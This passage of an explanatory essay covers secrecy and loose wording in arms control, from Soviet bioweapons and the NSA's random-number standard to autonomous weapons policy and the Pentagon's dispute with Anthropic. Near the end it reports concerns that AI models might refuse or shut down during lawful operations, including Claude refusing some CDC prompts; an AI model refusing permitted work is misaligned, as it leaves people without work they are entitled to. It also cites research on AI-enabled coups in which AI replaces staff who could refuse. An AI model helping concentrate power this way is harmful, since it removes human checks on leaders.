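How much Gorbachev knew is less clear. Leitenberg says Politburo papers prove "with absolute certainty" that Gorbachev knew of the illegal programme while denying it to Western leaders. David Hoffman is more cautious about the period before May 1990, and stresses that officials also lied to Gorbachev. After Zaikov's memo, Gorbachev could not have believed his own denials, though he may still not have known the programme's full extent.

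Gorbachev was also losing power. The Warsaw Pact was dissolving, Moscow was short of food, several republics wanted independence, and he was turning for support to the army and the KGB, which controlled much of the information he received. Secrecy probably made his political position harder, because he could present missile cuts to the world as an achievement but could not end this programme openly without admitting to it.

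Yeltsin admitted to the biological weapons programme and banned it by decree in April 1992. But he put General Anatoly Kuntsevich, one of the officials he had promised to dismiss, in charge of the commission overseeing the ban. That September the United States and Britain said the work was still going on. The three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg testified in 2014. The Washington Times (2025) reported a US government finding that Russia's offensive programme had "continued and evolved" from the Soviet one.

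### What the lack of inspections explains

Britain's original draft of the treaty included on-site inspections and a ban on research. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. CISSM concludes that, without verification, the Soviet Union was able to cheat for 18 years.

The best evidence for this is from 1986, when the Politburo planned to destroy its stockpiles because a different treaty might bring inspectors. Inspectors might also have settled the argument about Sverdlovsk in months instead of thirteen years. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, adds that an effective verification system would leave less room for loose accusations, so it could have helped clear up the yellow rain claims. In 2001 the United States nevertheless rejected a draft protocol that would have added verification to the BWC.

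But the lack of inspections was not why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons, and other countries still knew something about the Soviet programme. The US Defense Intelligence Agency concluded without inspections that Soviet work had gone "far beyond what is allowed", though Washington lacked evidence that would convince sceptics such as Meselson.

Inspections did not end the programme either. British and American experts first visited in January 1991. Their hosts lied to them about what they were seeing, and the visitors left more suspicious, but the work continued. In September 1992 Russia promised access to its military sites. Its negotiators then insisted on visits to American facilities in return, and on agreeing detailed definitions and procedures first, and by 1996 the process had ended.

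Regular inspections from 1975 would probably have made the huge production plants hard to hide. They would have done less to expose offensive research, since defensive research can look much the same in a laboratory.

### An American encryption standard

Secrecy can also separate an open institution from a secret one that advises it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes encryption standards that companies and governments use worldwide. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict them may be able to work out the secret keys. In 2006 NIST recommended four methods of generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

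In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, warned publicly that whoever designed the method could have given themselves a hidden way to predict its output. They did not accuse anyone of doing so. NIST kept the method in its standard for six more years.

In September 2013, newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014), the documents suggested that the NSA had sabotaged the method. A Benton Institute summary of that article quotes the documents' statement that the NSA "became the sole editor" of the standard.

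Within days, NIST denied that it would knowingly weaken a standard and reopened the text for public comment. NIST (2013) also "strongly" recommended that nobody use the method until the concerns had been resolved. In April 2014 NIST removed the method from the draft, kept the other three and advised users to switch. Threatpost quotes NIST as citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". The final version followed in 2015. That year an NSA research director called it regrettable that the NSA had kept supporting the method after the 2007 warning, but did not admit that the agency had sabotaged it.

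NIST's denial may well have been sincere, and it is a better example of the uninformed spokesman than anything in the Soviet case. The law required NIST to consult the NSA, which had far more cryptographers and did not have to explain its advice. NIST also published drafts and took public comments, which gave users a reason to trust the result. This openness did not help much while NIST was unable or unwilling to challenge the NSA. In July 2014 an outside committee told NIST that it needed enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

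Compared with the Soviet Union, NIST corrected itself quickly after the leak. It had less to hide, and it depended on outside cryptographers who could tell people to stop using its standards.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

In 1990 the United States and Britain caught Moscow cheating but raised the matter privately instead of announcing it. CISSM summarises their message to Moscow as "Let's settle quietly". As late as January 1993, a British minister told parliament that the exchanges were confidential and that the government had no plans to publish them (Hansard, 1993).

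One explanation, from the political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars* (2018), is that enemies sometimes keep the same secret because both want to limit the fighting. Carson calls this collusion. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. US intelligence knew, but the US government said nothing because an angry public might have demanded a wider war. The Soviet government hid its part for a similar reason. Such collusion can happen without any agreement, as long as both sides fear what would happen if the public found out.

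*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by Allison Carnegie and Carson, offers another explanation. Evidence of cheating often reveals how a government got it. If a state publishes an intercepted message, its rival will change its codes, and publishing a detail that only five people knew may get an informant killed. Carnegie and Carson argue that international organisations can reduce this problem if they are able to receive intelligence and keep it confidential. One of their examples is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

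In 1990 Britain had a defector, Pasechnik, to debrief, and neither government wanted to weaken Gorbachev while they were negotiating with him about Germany and nuclear arms. Moscow already knew that Pasechnik had left, so the motive for secrecy was closer to the fear of consequences that Carson describes than to the need to protect sources.

Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 on which Western leaders and officials privately pressed Moscow to close the programme, without success. They did secure the visits of January 1991, which was more than the Reagan administration had achieved through years of public accusations. But Reagan's officials had no source like Pasechnik, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of publicity. Meanwhile, the treaty's other members had to rely on Soviet denials that two governments knew to be false.

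If governments collude by concealing some of the violations they find, the measurements discussed earlier will overstate compliance where they rely on public records. The error is probably largest in security, where exposing a violation is riskiest.

### The case for secrecy

Openness helped the Soviet programme in one respect. Leitenberg criticises the US Department of Defense for publishing technical details of its biological bomblets in the 1960s and 1970s, which the Soviet Union apparently copied. No public benefit could justify releasing those designs.

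Secrecy can also make compromise possible. The Cuban missile crisis ended partly because President Kennedy privately promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He insisted that Moscow keep this secret, since an open trade would have angered Turkey, other allies and many American voters. The public heard only that Khrushchev had backed down. McGeorge Bundy, who had helped keep the secret, later wrote that it had misled people into thinking it was enough to stand firm, which was a real harm but a much smaller one than a nuclear war.

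These examples justify hiding a weapon's design, an informant's name or a concession during a crisis, but not an entire programme that breaks a public promise, such as the one the Soviet Union hid for two decades. The distinction is not always easy to apply. In Korea, for example, the presence of Soviet pilots was itself the dangerous fact, so withholding only their names would not have helped.

When a government has to hide a whole activity, a lot depends on whether someone outside that activity knows all of it and has the power to object. CISSM notes that the Soviet Union had no legislative committee with that knowledge and power. The United States has several, but the FBI and the Army still ran their deception for months before anyone at the White House heard of it.

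### AI projects under classification

A military AI project may need less of a cover story than Biopreparat did, because the same model can serve civilian and military customers. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced versions of its Claude models for US national security agencies, and said they refuse less often when working with classified material. A sensible reason for this is that an intelligence analyst has to discuss things a public chatbot should avoid. But an outsider who tests the public model cannot be sure how the national security versions behave.

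The US government keeps much of its use and testing of AI out of public view. An April 2025 White House memo on federal AI exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from the inventories that other agencies must publish, and the government has not released its 2026 framework for testing AI models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed NIST's AI safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to work with the defence and intelligence agencies on evaluating AI systems. There is no evidence that any agency has distorted its evaluations. But to challenge secret advice, the center will need the expertise that NIST lacked in 2006.

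Companies can keep secrets of this kind without any classification. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers may use their most capable systems internally long before the public or the government knows what those systems can do. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued the same year that developing very advanced AI in secret would leave too few experts looking for dangerous flaws. Zilinskas describes a similar problem in the Soviet Ministry of Defence, where the people best placed to object could not see the evidence. The parallel is imperfect, because company employees can resign and talk to journalists more safely than Pasechnik could.

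Some parts of an AI project are harder to hide than a laboratory. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, and its electricity use is conspicuous. It is much harder to see what the computers inside are doing, and changing a model's purpose may require only new training data or instructions.

AI may also reduce the number of people who have to know a secret. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that leaders have always needed human staff, who can refuse to cooperate, and that AI systems could replace many of them. In the earlier arithmetic, a secret shared by 30 people had about a 26% chance of coming out in a year. If AI agents did most of the work and only five people knew, the chance would fall to about 5%.

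## How the wording of autonomous weapons rules leaves room for conduct

A government usually hides a programme because it would break a promise. If the promise is loosely worded, the government can change its conduct a great deal without breaking it, and so may have no need to hide the change. Governments have published many rules on autonomous weapons, for example, without agreeing on what the main terms mean.

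### One drone under three standards

In a more detailed version of the drone example from the invented pledge, an officer launches the drone into a ten-by-ten-kilometre area and sets it to look for one model of enemy tank. It searches for up to 40 minutes, attacks the first vehicle that its software identifies as that model, and lands if it finds none. While the radio link works, an operator can call off an attack but does not have to approve it. If the enemy jams the link, the drone continues alone. Its software does not learn during the flight.

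In the United States, this drone would come under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from the first version, in 2012, and the directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the US government said that the right level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not require manual control.

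Other terms in the directive are more exact. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, so the drone qualifies even while an operator is watching. The drone would be only "semi-autonomous" if the officer had picked out a particular formation of tanks. Choosing a model of tank is not enough, because the directive explicitly excludes general types of target from its definition of a specific group.

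The drone therefore needs a senior review. The Pentagon's policy chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior research official must approve it before formal development. The first two and an acquisition official must approve it again before anyone fields it. They check, among other things, that the drone can complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that lawyers have reviewed it. The review does not require a person to approve each target or the radio link to keep working. If the officials are satisfied, the directive permits the drone.

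Many other states and the International Committee of the Red Cross prefer the phrase "meaningful human control." The British campaign group Article 36 brought it into the debate in 2013, and states have never agreed on a definition. Since 2021, the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or that target people. It would restrict the rest to targets that are military by nature, limit how long and over what area they operate, and keep them away from civilians. It would also require that a person be able to supervise the weapon and switch it off in time.

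A tank is military by nature, and the 40-minute limit and the marked area are the kinds of limits the Red Cross asks for. With the link working, the drone would probably meet the Red Cross's terms if there were no civilians in the area, but that is unlikely across a hundred square kilometres. With the link jammed, it would fail because nobody could stop it. A defence ministry could use the same phrase and reach a different answer, arguing that the officer exercised meaningful control before launch by choosing the target type, the area and the time limit.

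China's standard is the narrowest. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China described an "unacceptable" autonomous weapon as one that is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expected. The drone is lethal, but it looks for tanks and does not learn, so it falls outside this definition whether or not the link works.

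Hardly any armed force would want a weapon with all five features, and one that killed regardless of its target would already break the laws of war. China could therefore support a ban on weapons with all five features while barely limiting its own programmes. The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons as ones that people can suspend at any time. The jammed drone does not meet that description, so it fits neither category.

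| Standard | May the drone attack while the link works? | May it attack when the enemy jams the link? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, once senior officials approve it | Yes, if their approval covers this mode |
| The Red Cross's limits | Only where there are no civilians | No |
| China's definition of an unacceptable weapon | Yes | Yes, though it would not be "acceptable" |

### How conduct can change under the same words

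Suppose the Pentagon approves an autonomous drone that attacks tanks. In the first year, officers use it over empty desert and an operator watches every flight. In the second, they have more drones than operators, and nobody watches most of the flights. In the third, a software update lets the drone attack fuel trucks too. In each year, the government could say that its commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment," because the word "appropriate" sets no minimum.

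The fuel trucks might require a new review, but only if the new targets "substantially differ" from those that officials had approved. A series of small updates might never require one, even if together they produced a very different weapon. The word "minimize" is similarly flexible. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Some tolerance for failure is sensible, since the only way to eliminate the risk is never to fire, but this wording also means that officials may accept more mistakes when a mission seems more important.

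The directive does contain promises that a government could clearly break. The Pentagon would violate it by fielding this drone with neither a review nor a waiver, but outsiders would struggle to find out. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declines to discuss the review process for "any particular weapon system". According to Breaking Defense, the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Perhaps nobody was building weapons that required one, or designers were taking care to stay within the exemptions. Congress may know more than the public, because a law passed in December 2024 requires that it receive annual reports on approvals and waivers.

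The directive's exemptions are fairly broad. Semi-autonomous weapons need no senior review, and neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking incoming equipment. The directive does not apply at all to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. If an unarmed drone used AI to find a target and sent the coordinates to a gun crew, the directive would not cover the drone, even though its software had made the most important judgment. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system.

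### Escape clauses

Some rules also state when a government may set them aside. A common wording is "where consistent with national security". If a defence ministry used that wording in a promise to publish the number of autonomous strikes each year, it could publish nothing and still claim to have kept its word. The ministry would decide for itself what security required, and it would not have to give reasons.

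How much such a clause weakens a rule depends largely on whether anyone else can review its use. The GATT trade agreement lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as war. Governments argued for decades about whether this wording left the judgment entirely to the member. In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could at least examine whether those circumstances existed. It then decided in Russia's favour. The United States rejects the panel's reading. Trade lawyers still have a forum where they can argue the point, but nobody has created one for military AI.

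Directive 3000.09 also has an escape clause, which lets the deputy secretary of defence waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The clause does not define urgent need, set an expiry date or require an announcement. The rule on human judgment still applies, but it is much easier to satisfy than the review.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) contains a stricter exception. It tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. An agency head may grant an exception for up to a year, but must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Since a narrow exception is evidently not difficult to draft, the weapons directive may have been worded more loosely to allow more freedom in a war than the White House wanted agencies to have in choosing suppliers.

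### The rewrite ordered in 2026

In the same memorandum, signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump told the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline, so the 2023 wording discussed above may no longer be current.

The order drew criticism. Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon will prevent a "compressed" rewrite from unintentionally harming Americans and allies (DefenseScoop, *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommends an update to the definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

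The memorandum describes the new version only roughly. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command", and AI in general must be controllable, meaning people can monitor it and take corrective action "as needed". The memorandum does not require a person to approve strikes. It also does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", though the Pentagon could keep that phrase in the new version.

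Keeping the policy would not guarantee much continuity, because the people who decide what is appropriate have changed. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued in January that moving too slowly on military AI is riskier than "imperfect alignment", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Without changing the policy's wording, officials who share his view could approve weapons that their predecessors would have rejected.

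The Pentagon's contracts raise the same issue. Hegseth ordered in January that AI companies accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon took coercive measures against it. Because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, the word "lawful" restricts their use only to what is allowed by the general laws of war and whatever domestic rules the government has chosen to keep.

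### Falling support at the military AI summits

Governments have also tried to agree on international wording through the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit has produced a political declaration. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, records how support has changed.

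| Summit | Text | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 in the first weeks | No | No |

Fewer than half of the 85 states that attended the 2026 summit in Spain had endorsed the text by late February. More joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 names. RSIS points to a loss of momentum after the organisers postponed the summit, and to worsening relations between the United States and both China and Europe.

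These numbers are better evidence about diplomacy than about weapons. The declarations are not binding, so the United States could endorse the 2024 text without canceling any project and did not need to refuse the 2026 text to start one. Ukraine endorsed the 2026 text while using AI-guided drones in combat, and nothing suggests that it saw a contradiction. But because the United States refused the 2026 text, critics have one fewer public promise to compare with its conduct.

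### A UN mandate that leaves the result open

States that want binding rules have mostly sought them through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which parties can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a proposal. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, calls this a de facto veto and notes that the parties last adopted a protocol in 2003.

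The UN General Assembly has no such rule. On October 29, 2026, its First Committee, where every UN member has a vote, called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to 5, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against.

The resolution is only a recommendation, and "instrument" can mean either a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines, so support from 163 governments doesn't show that all of them want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports a lower count, made during the CCW's own conference three weeks later. Even that count covers states "supporting or open to" binding rules, so it includes both committed supporters and governments that have merely not ruled out a treaty.

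Before the conference, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru had proposed that the CCW negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, and a group of seven countries wanted one by 2027. The conference adopted neither proposal. The legal news service Jurist reports that it ended in Geneva on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "international instrument". States will not decide whether it should be binding until the experts have finished.

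Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. It also cited its own earlier paper, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. One likely reason is that some American defence leaders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, believe the country may have to develop these weapons if its competitors do. The June memorandum claims that competitors already use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". One might expect a government that believes this to want a binding rule for its rivals, unless it also thinks they would break it.

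The United States and Russia have candidly warned other governments not to expect them to accept a ban, which is less misleading than joining one and ignoring it. The compromise on the mandate is harder to interpret, because governments that want a treaty can tell voters that negotiations on an instrument are under way, while those that oppose one can tell their militaries that they have conceded nothing. Both claims will remain true until the experts finish their draft.

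### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

According to the White House, U.S. President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The Lima statement calls for human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, the summit text in Seoul had called for human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions, and China did not endorse it. The Lima wording leaves out any AI that might detect a missile launch, estimate the size of the attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to act and one recommendation on the screen would still be making the decision. The statement also does not specify which human has to be in control,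 so the secret American instructions that let commanders use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president would have been consistent with it.

Neither side can check whether the other is keeping to the statement. The two leaders did not set up inspections, data exchanges or regular reports, and any of these would be hard to arrange because the evidence is in the software and procedures of nuclear command, which both governments guard closely. Watching an officer at a console would not show whether the officer could overrule the machine.

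The statement's current standing is uncertain. RSIS notes that in 2025 every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a General Assembly resolution about the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. These votes do not repudiate the statement, since governments often reject a resolution because of some other clause in it. The White House memorandum of June 2026 may matter more. It rescinded Biden's earlier memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include his ban on agencies removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use.

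The new memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons, though it calls for a classified annex that might. Other American rules may still require human control, and there is no sign that the United States intends to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But the ban was more specific than the sentence from Lima, and it applied directly to American officials.

### The defence of vague wording

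The most obvious advantage of vague wording is that it lets governments agree. The United States and Russia could accept two more years of work on an "instrument" because the word did not commit them to a treaty. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the November conference, and his foreign ministry called the result a "significant step forward" and argued, probably correctly, that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible.

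The usual alternative is for willing states to negotiate outside the CCW. When CCW members could not agree to ban anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, supporters of the bans did this and concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008. Both treaties are much clearer than anything the CCW has produced on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined either.

Vague terms can also outlast changes in technology. The hypothetical pledge that a person would approve every strike needed an exemption for anti-missile guns from the start. The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" allows for those guns, the drone and weapons not yet designed. Technical definitions go out of date more easily. If a treaty banned only weapons that learn during a mission, an army could train the software between missions and still comply.

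This is a better argument for a flexible standard than for flexible procedures. The Pentagon could keep the word "appropriate" and still publish how many weapons it has reviewed, rejected and exempted. Some details of individual reviews would help an enemy, but it is hard to see how the totals would.

CCW members have agreed on fairly precise language by consensus before. In 1995 they banned laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. An engineer can usually tell whether a design falls under that ban, although it deliberately excludes accidental blinding by other military lasers. But governments accepted those terms before any army relied on blinding lasers, whereas autonomous weapons are already in use. The states with the most to lose from an exact definition of autonomous weapons can also veto it.

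## How militaries use AI compared with what their governments say

Governments that use AI in their armed forces often assure the public that a person makes the final decision to attack. Their conduct could contradict this more easily than it could contradict a vaguer assurance, such as "appropriate levels of human judgment". But a person can make the final decision by pressing a button, so the assurance means little without some idea of what that person had time to check.

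### How an approval loses its substance

If an AI system recommends 200 targets during a ten-hour shift and one officer has to approve or reject each of them, the officer has three minutes per target without breaks. That may be long enough to compare a photograph with a map, but it is probably too short to find out where the intelligence came from, look for evidence against it and ask who else is in the building.

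| Time a proper check takes | Targets one officer can check in ten hours | Officers needed for 200 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1,800 | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 200 | 1 |
| 15 minutes | 40 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 20 |

An army that has one officer to check targets and needs five can wait, attack fewer targets or shorten each check. In a war, shortening the checks is easiest, and it can happen without an order. If the system is right 90% of the time, an officer who approves all 200 targets in a shift will be right about 180 times and may never hear about the 20 or so mistakes. Rejecting a target takes more effort, because the officer may have to justify the decision to a commander who wanted the strike. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence *automation bias*.

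Time pressure can have the same effect when there is only one target. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew fired and killed both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A person made the final decision but had little basis for rejecting the system's classification.

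Better training should reduce over-reliance on AI, though a little knowledge may increase it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Over-reliance was most common among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft in a survey, so the result may not apply to trained officers in combat.

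Armies rarely publish how many recommendations each officer received, how long the officer spent on them or how many the officer rejected. An outsider would want these figures to judge whether the officer's approval means anything.

### American orders to move faster

The US military confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the 2026 conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Without figures of the kind just described, outsiders can neither confirm nor refute the claim that humans make those decisions.

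The Pentagon's orders have mostly been about speed. On January 9, 2026, it issued three coordinated memoranda, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises as an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) The plan created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Read literally, that power covers the senior review of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, which is a Pentagon policy and not a statute. There is no public sign that the board has waived the review. In June, President Trump issued his own order to speed up the adoption of AI.

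On September 30 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Under a one-page memo of November 30, the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to begin operating by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

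Creating a combatant command requires legislation. According to the memo, officials expected to consult Congress by the end of December, but if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The memo defines the mission as building cheap unmanned forces quickly and at scale while "winning the cost exchange", or making each engagement cost the enemy more than it costs the United States. The definition does not mention human judgment, but it does not need to repeat rules that already apply to the whole department.

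None of this contradicts the government, which has said publicly that it wants more autonomous weapons sooner. The danger is that the number of weapons will grow faster than the number of people who supervise them. This drift could happen without any change in the stated policy.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed rules that would make such drift easier to detect. Its draft of the annual defence bill, completed on June 10, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but gives more detail about what that requires. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise an autonomous system, stop it and take manual control. The system would also have to record the data and logic it used to select targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses. The drone in the earlier example would have difficulty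 meeting these requirements because it carries on alone when the enemy jams its radio link.

The draft would also write the senior review into law, so a board that can waive only non-statutory requirements could not waive it. It would prohibit the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets. The same text urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so the committee is not trying to slow the military down. The rules could fail if the Pentagon's independent testing office lacks the capacity to check that weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

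### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the U.S. military over the use of its Claude models has produced an unusually detailed public record of what the Pentagon wanted from an AI supplier. Much of that record comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts.

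The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but "prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". Anthropic had no technical means to enforce this contractual ban and could not see the military's prompts, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word, much as members of a treaty without inspections rely on one another.

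In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. The word "lawful" did not satisfy the company because a promise to obey the law would not prevent any surveillance that is legal mainly because nobody could do it before.

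The Pentagon held that elected leaders and their appointees decide how the military fights, and that a supplier must not have a veto. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. But a rule that requires a phone call during an operation would worry any commander, and the Pentagon did not have to buy a product on those terms.

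Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused the terms, though he stressed in Amodei (2026), *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, that Anthropic wanted to help defend the United States.

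On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on March 3 he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts have reached different conclusions.

| Government action | What the courts have decided |
|---|---|
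| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it on August 27 |
| Designation under the Pentagon's own procurement law (Section 3252) | Lin struck it down on August 27 |
| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25, by 2–1 |

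The last designation is therefore still in force. JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in the spring that it bars the use of Claude in Pentagon work on covered systems but leaves contractors free to use it elsewhere. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

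The disagreement comes partly from the wording of the two laws. Section 3252 concerns what "an adversary" might do to sabotage or subvert a system, while the other law concerns "any person". The appeals court held that the other law does not require bad intentions, so it considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, objects that this treats an open contract term like sabotage. Judge Karen Henderson dissented for a similar reason.

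The two courts contradict each other, however, on whether the government was punishing Anthropic for its views. Lin found that it was. She pointed out that within a single week Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that "we are very close here" on a new contract. The government also changed its account of the danger. In mid-March Michael warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation. The government later accepted that the company had no access to models once it had delivered them, and argued instead that a future version might be sabotaged.

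The appeals court rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. It was concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). This concern applies even without remote access, because a model's training can make it refuse a request. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Joel Thayer, whose think tank backed the Pentagon, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product.

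Neither court had to decide whether the military has used AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon has said that it does not intend to use Claude for either, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It could mean this and still demand the right to do both, since a government may want to keep an option it does not plan to use. If it never uses the option, its conduct will be stricter than its policy, as with the first use of nuclear weapons. But the dispute shows that the Pentagon was unwilling to make its stated intention a contractual duty, even one the other party had no way to check.

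### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

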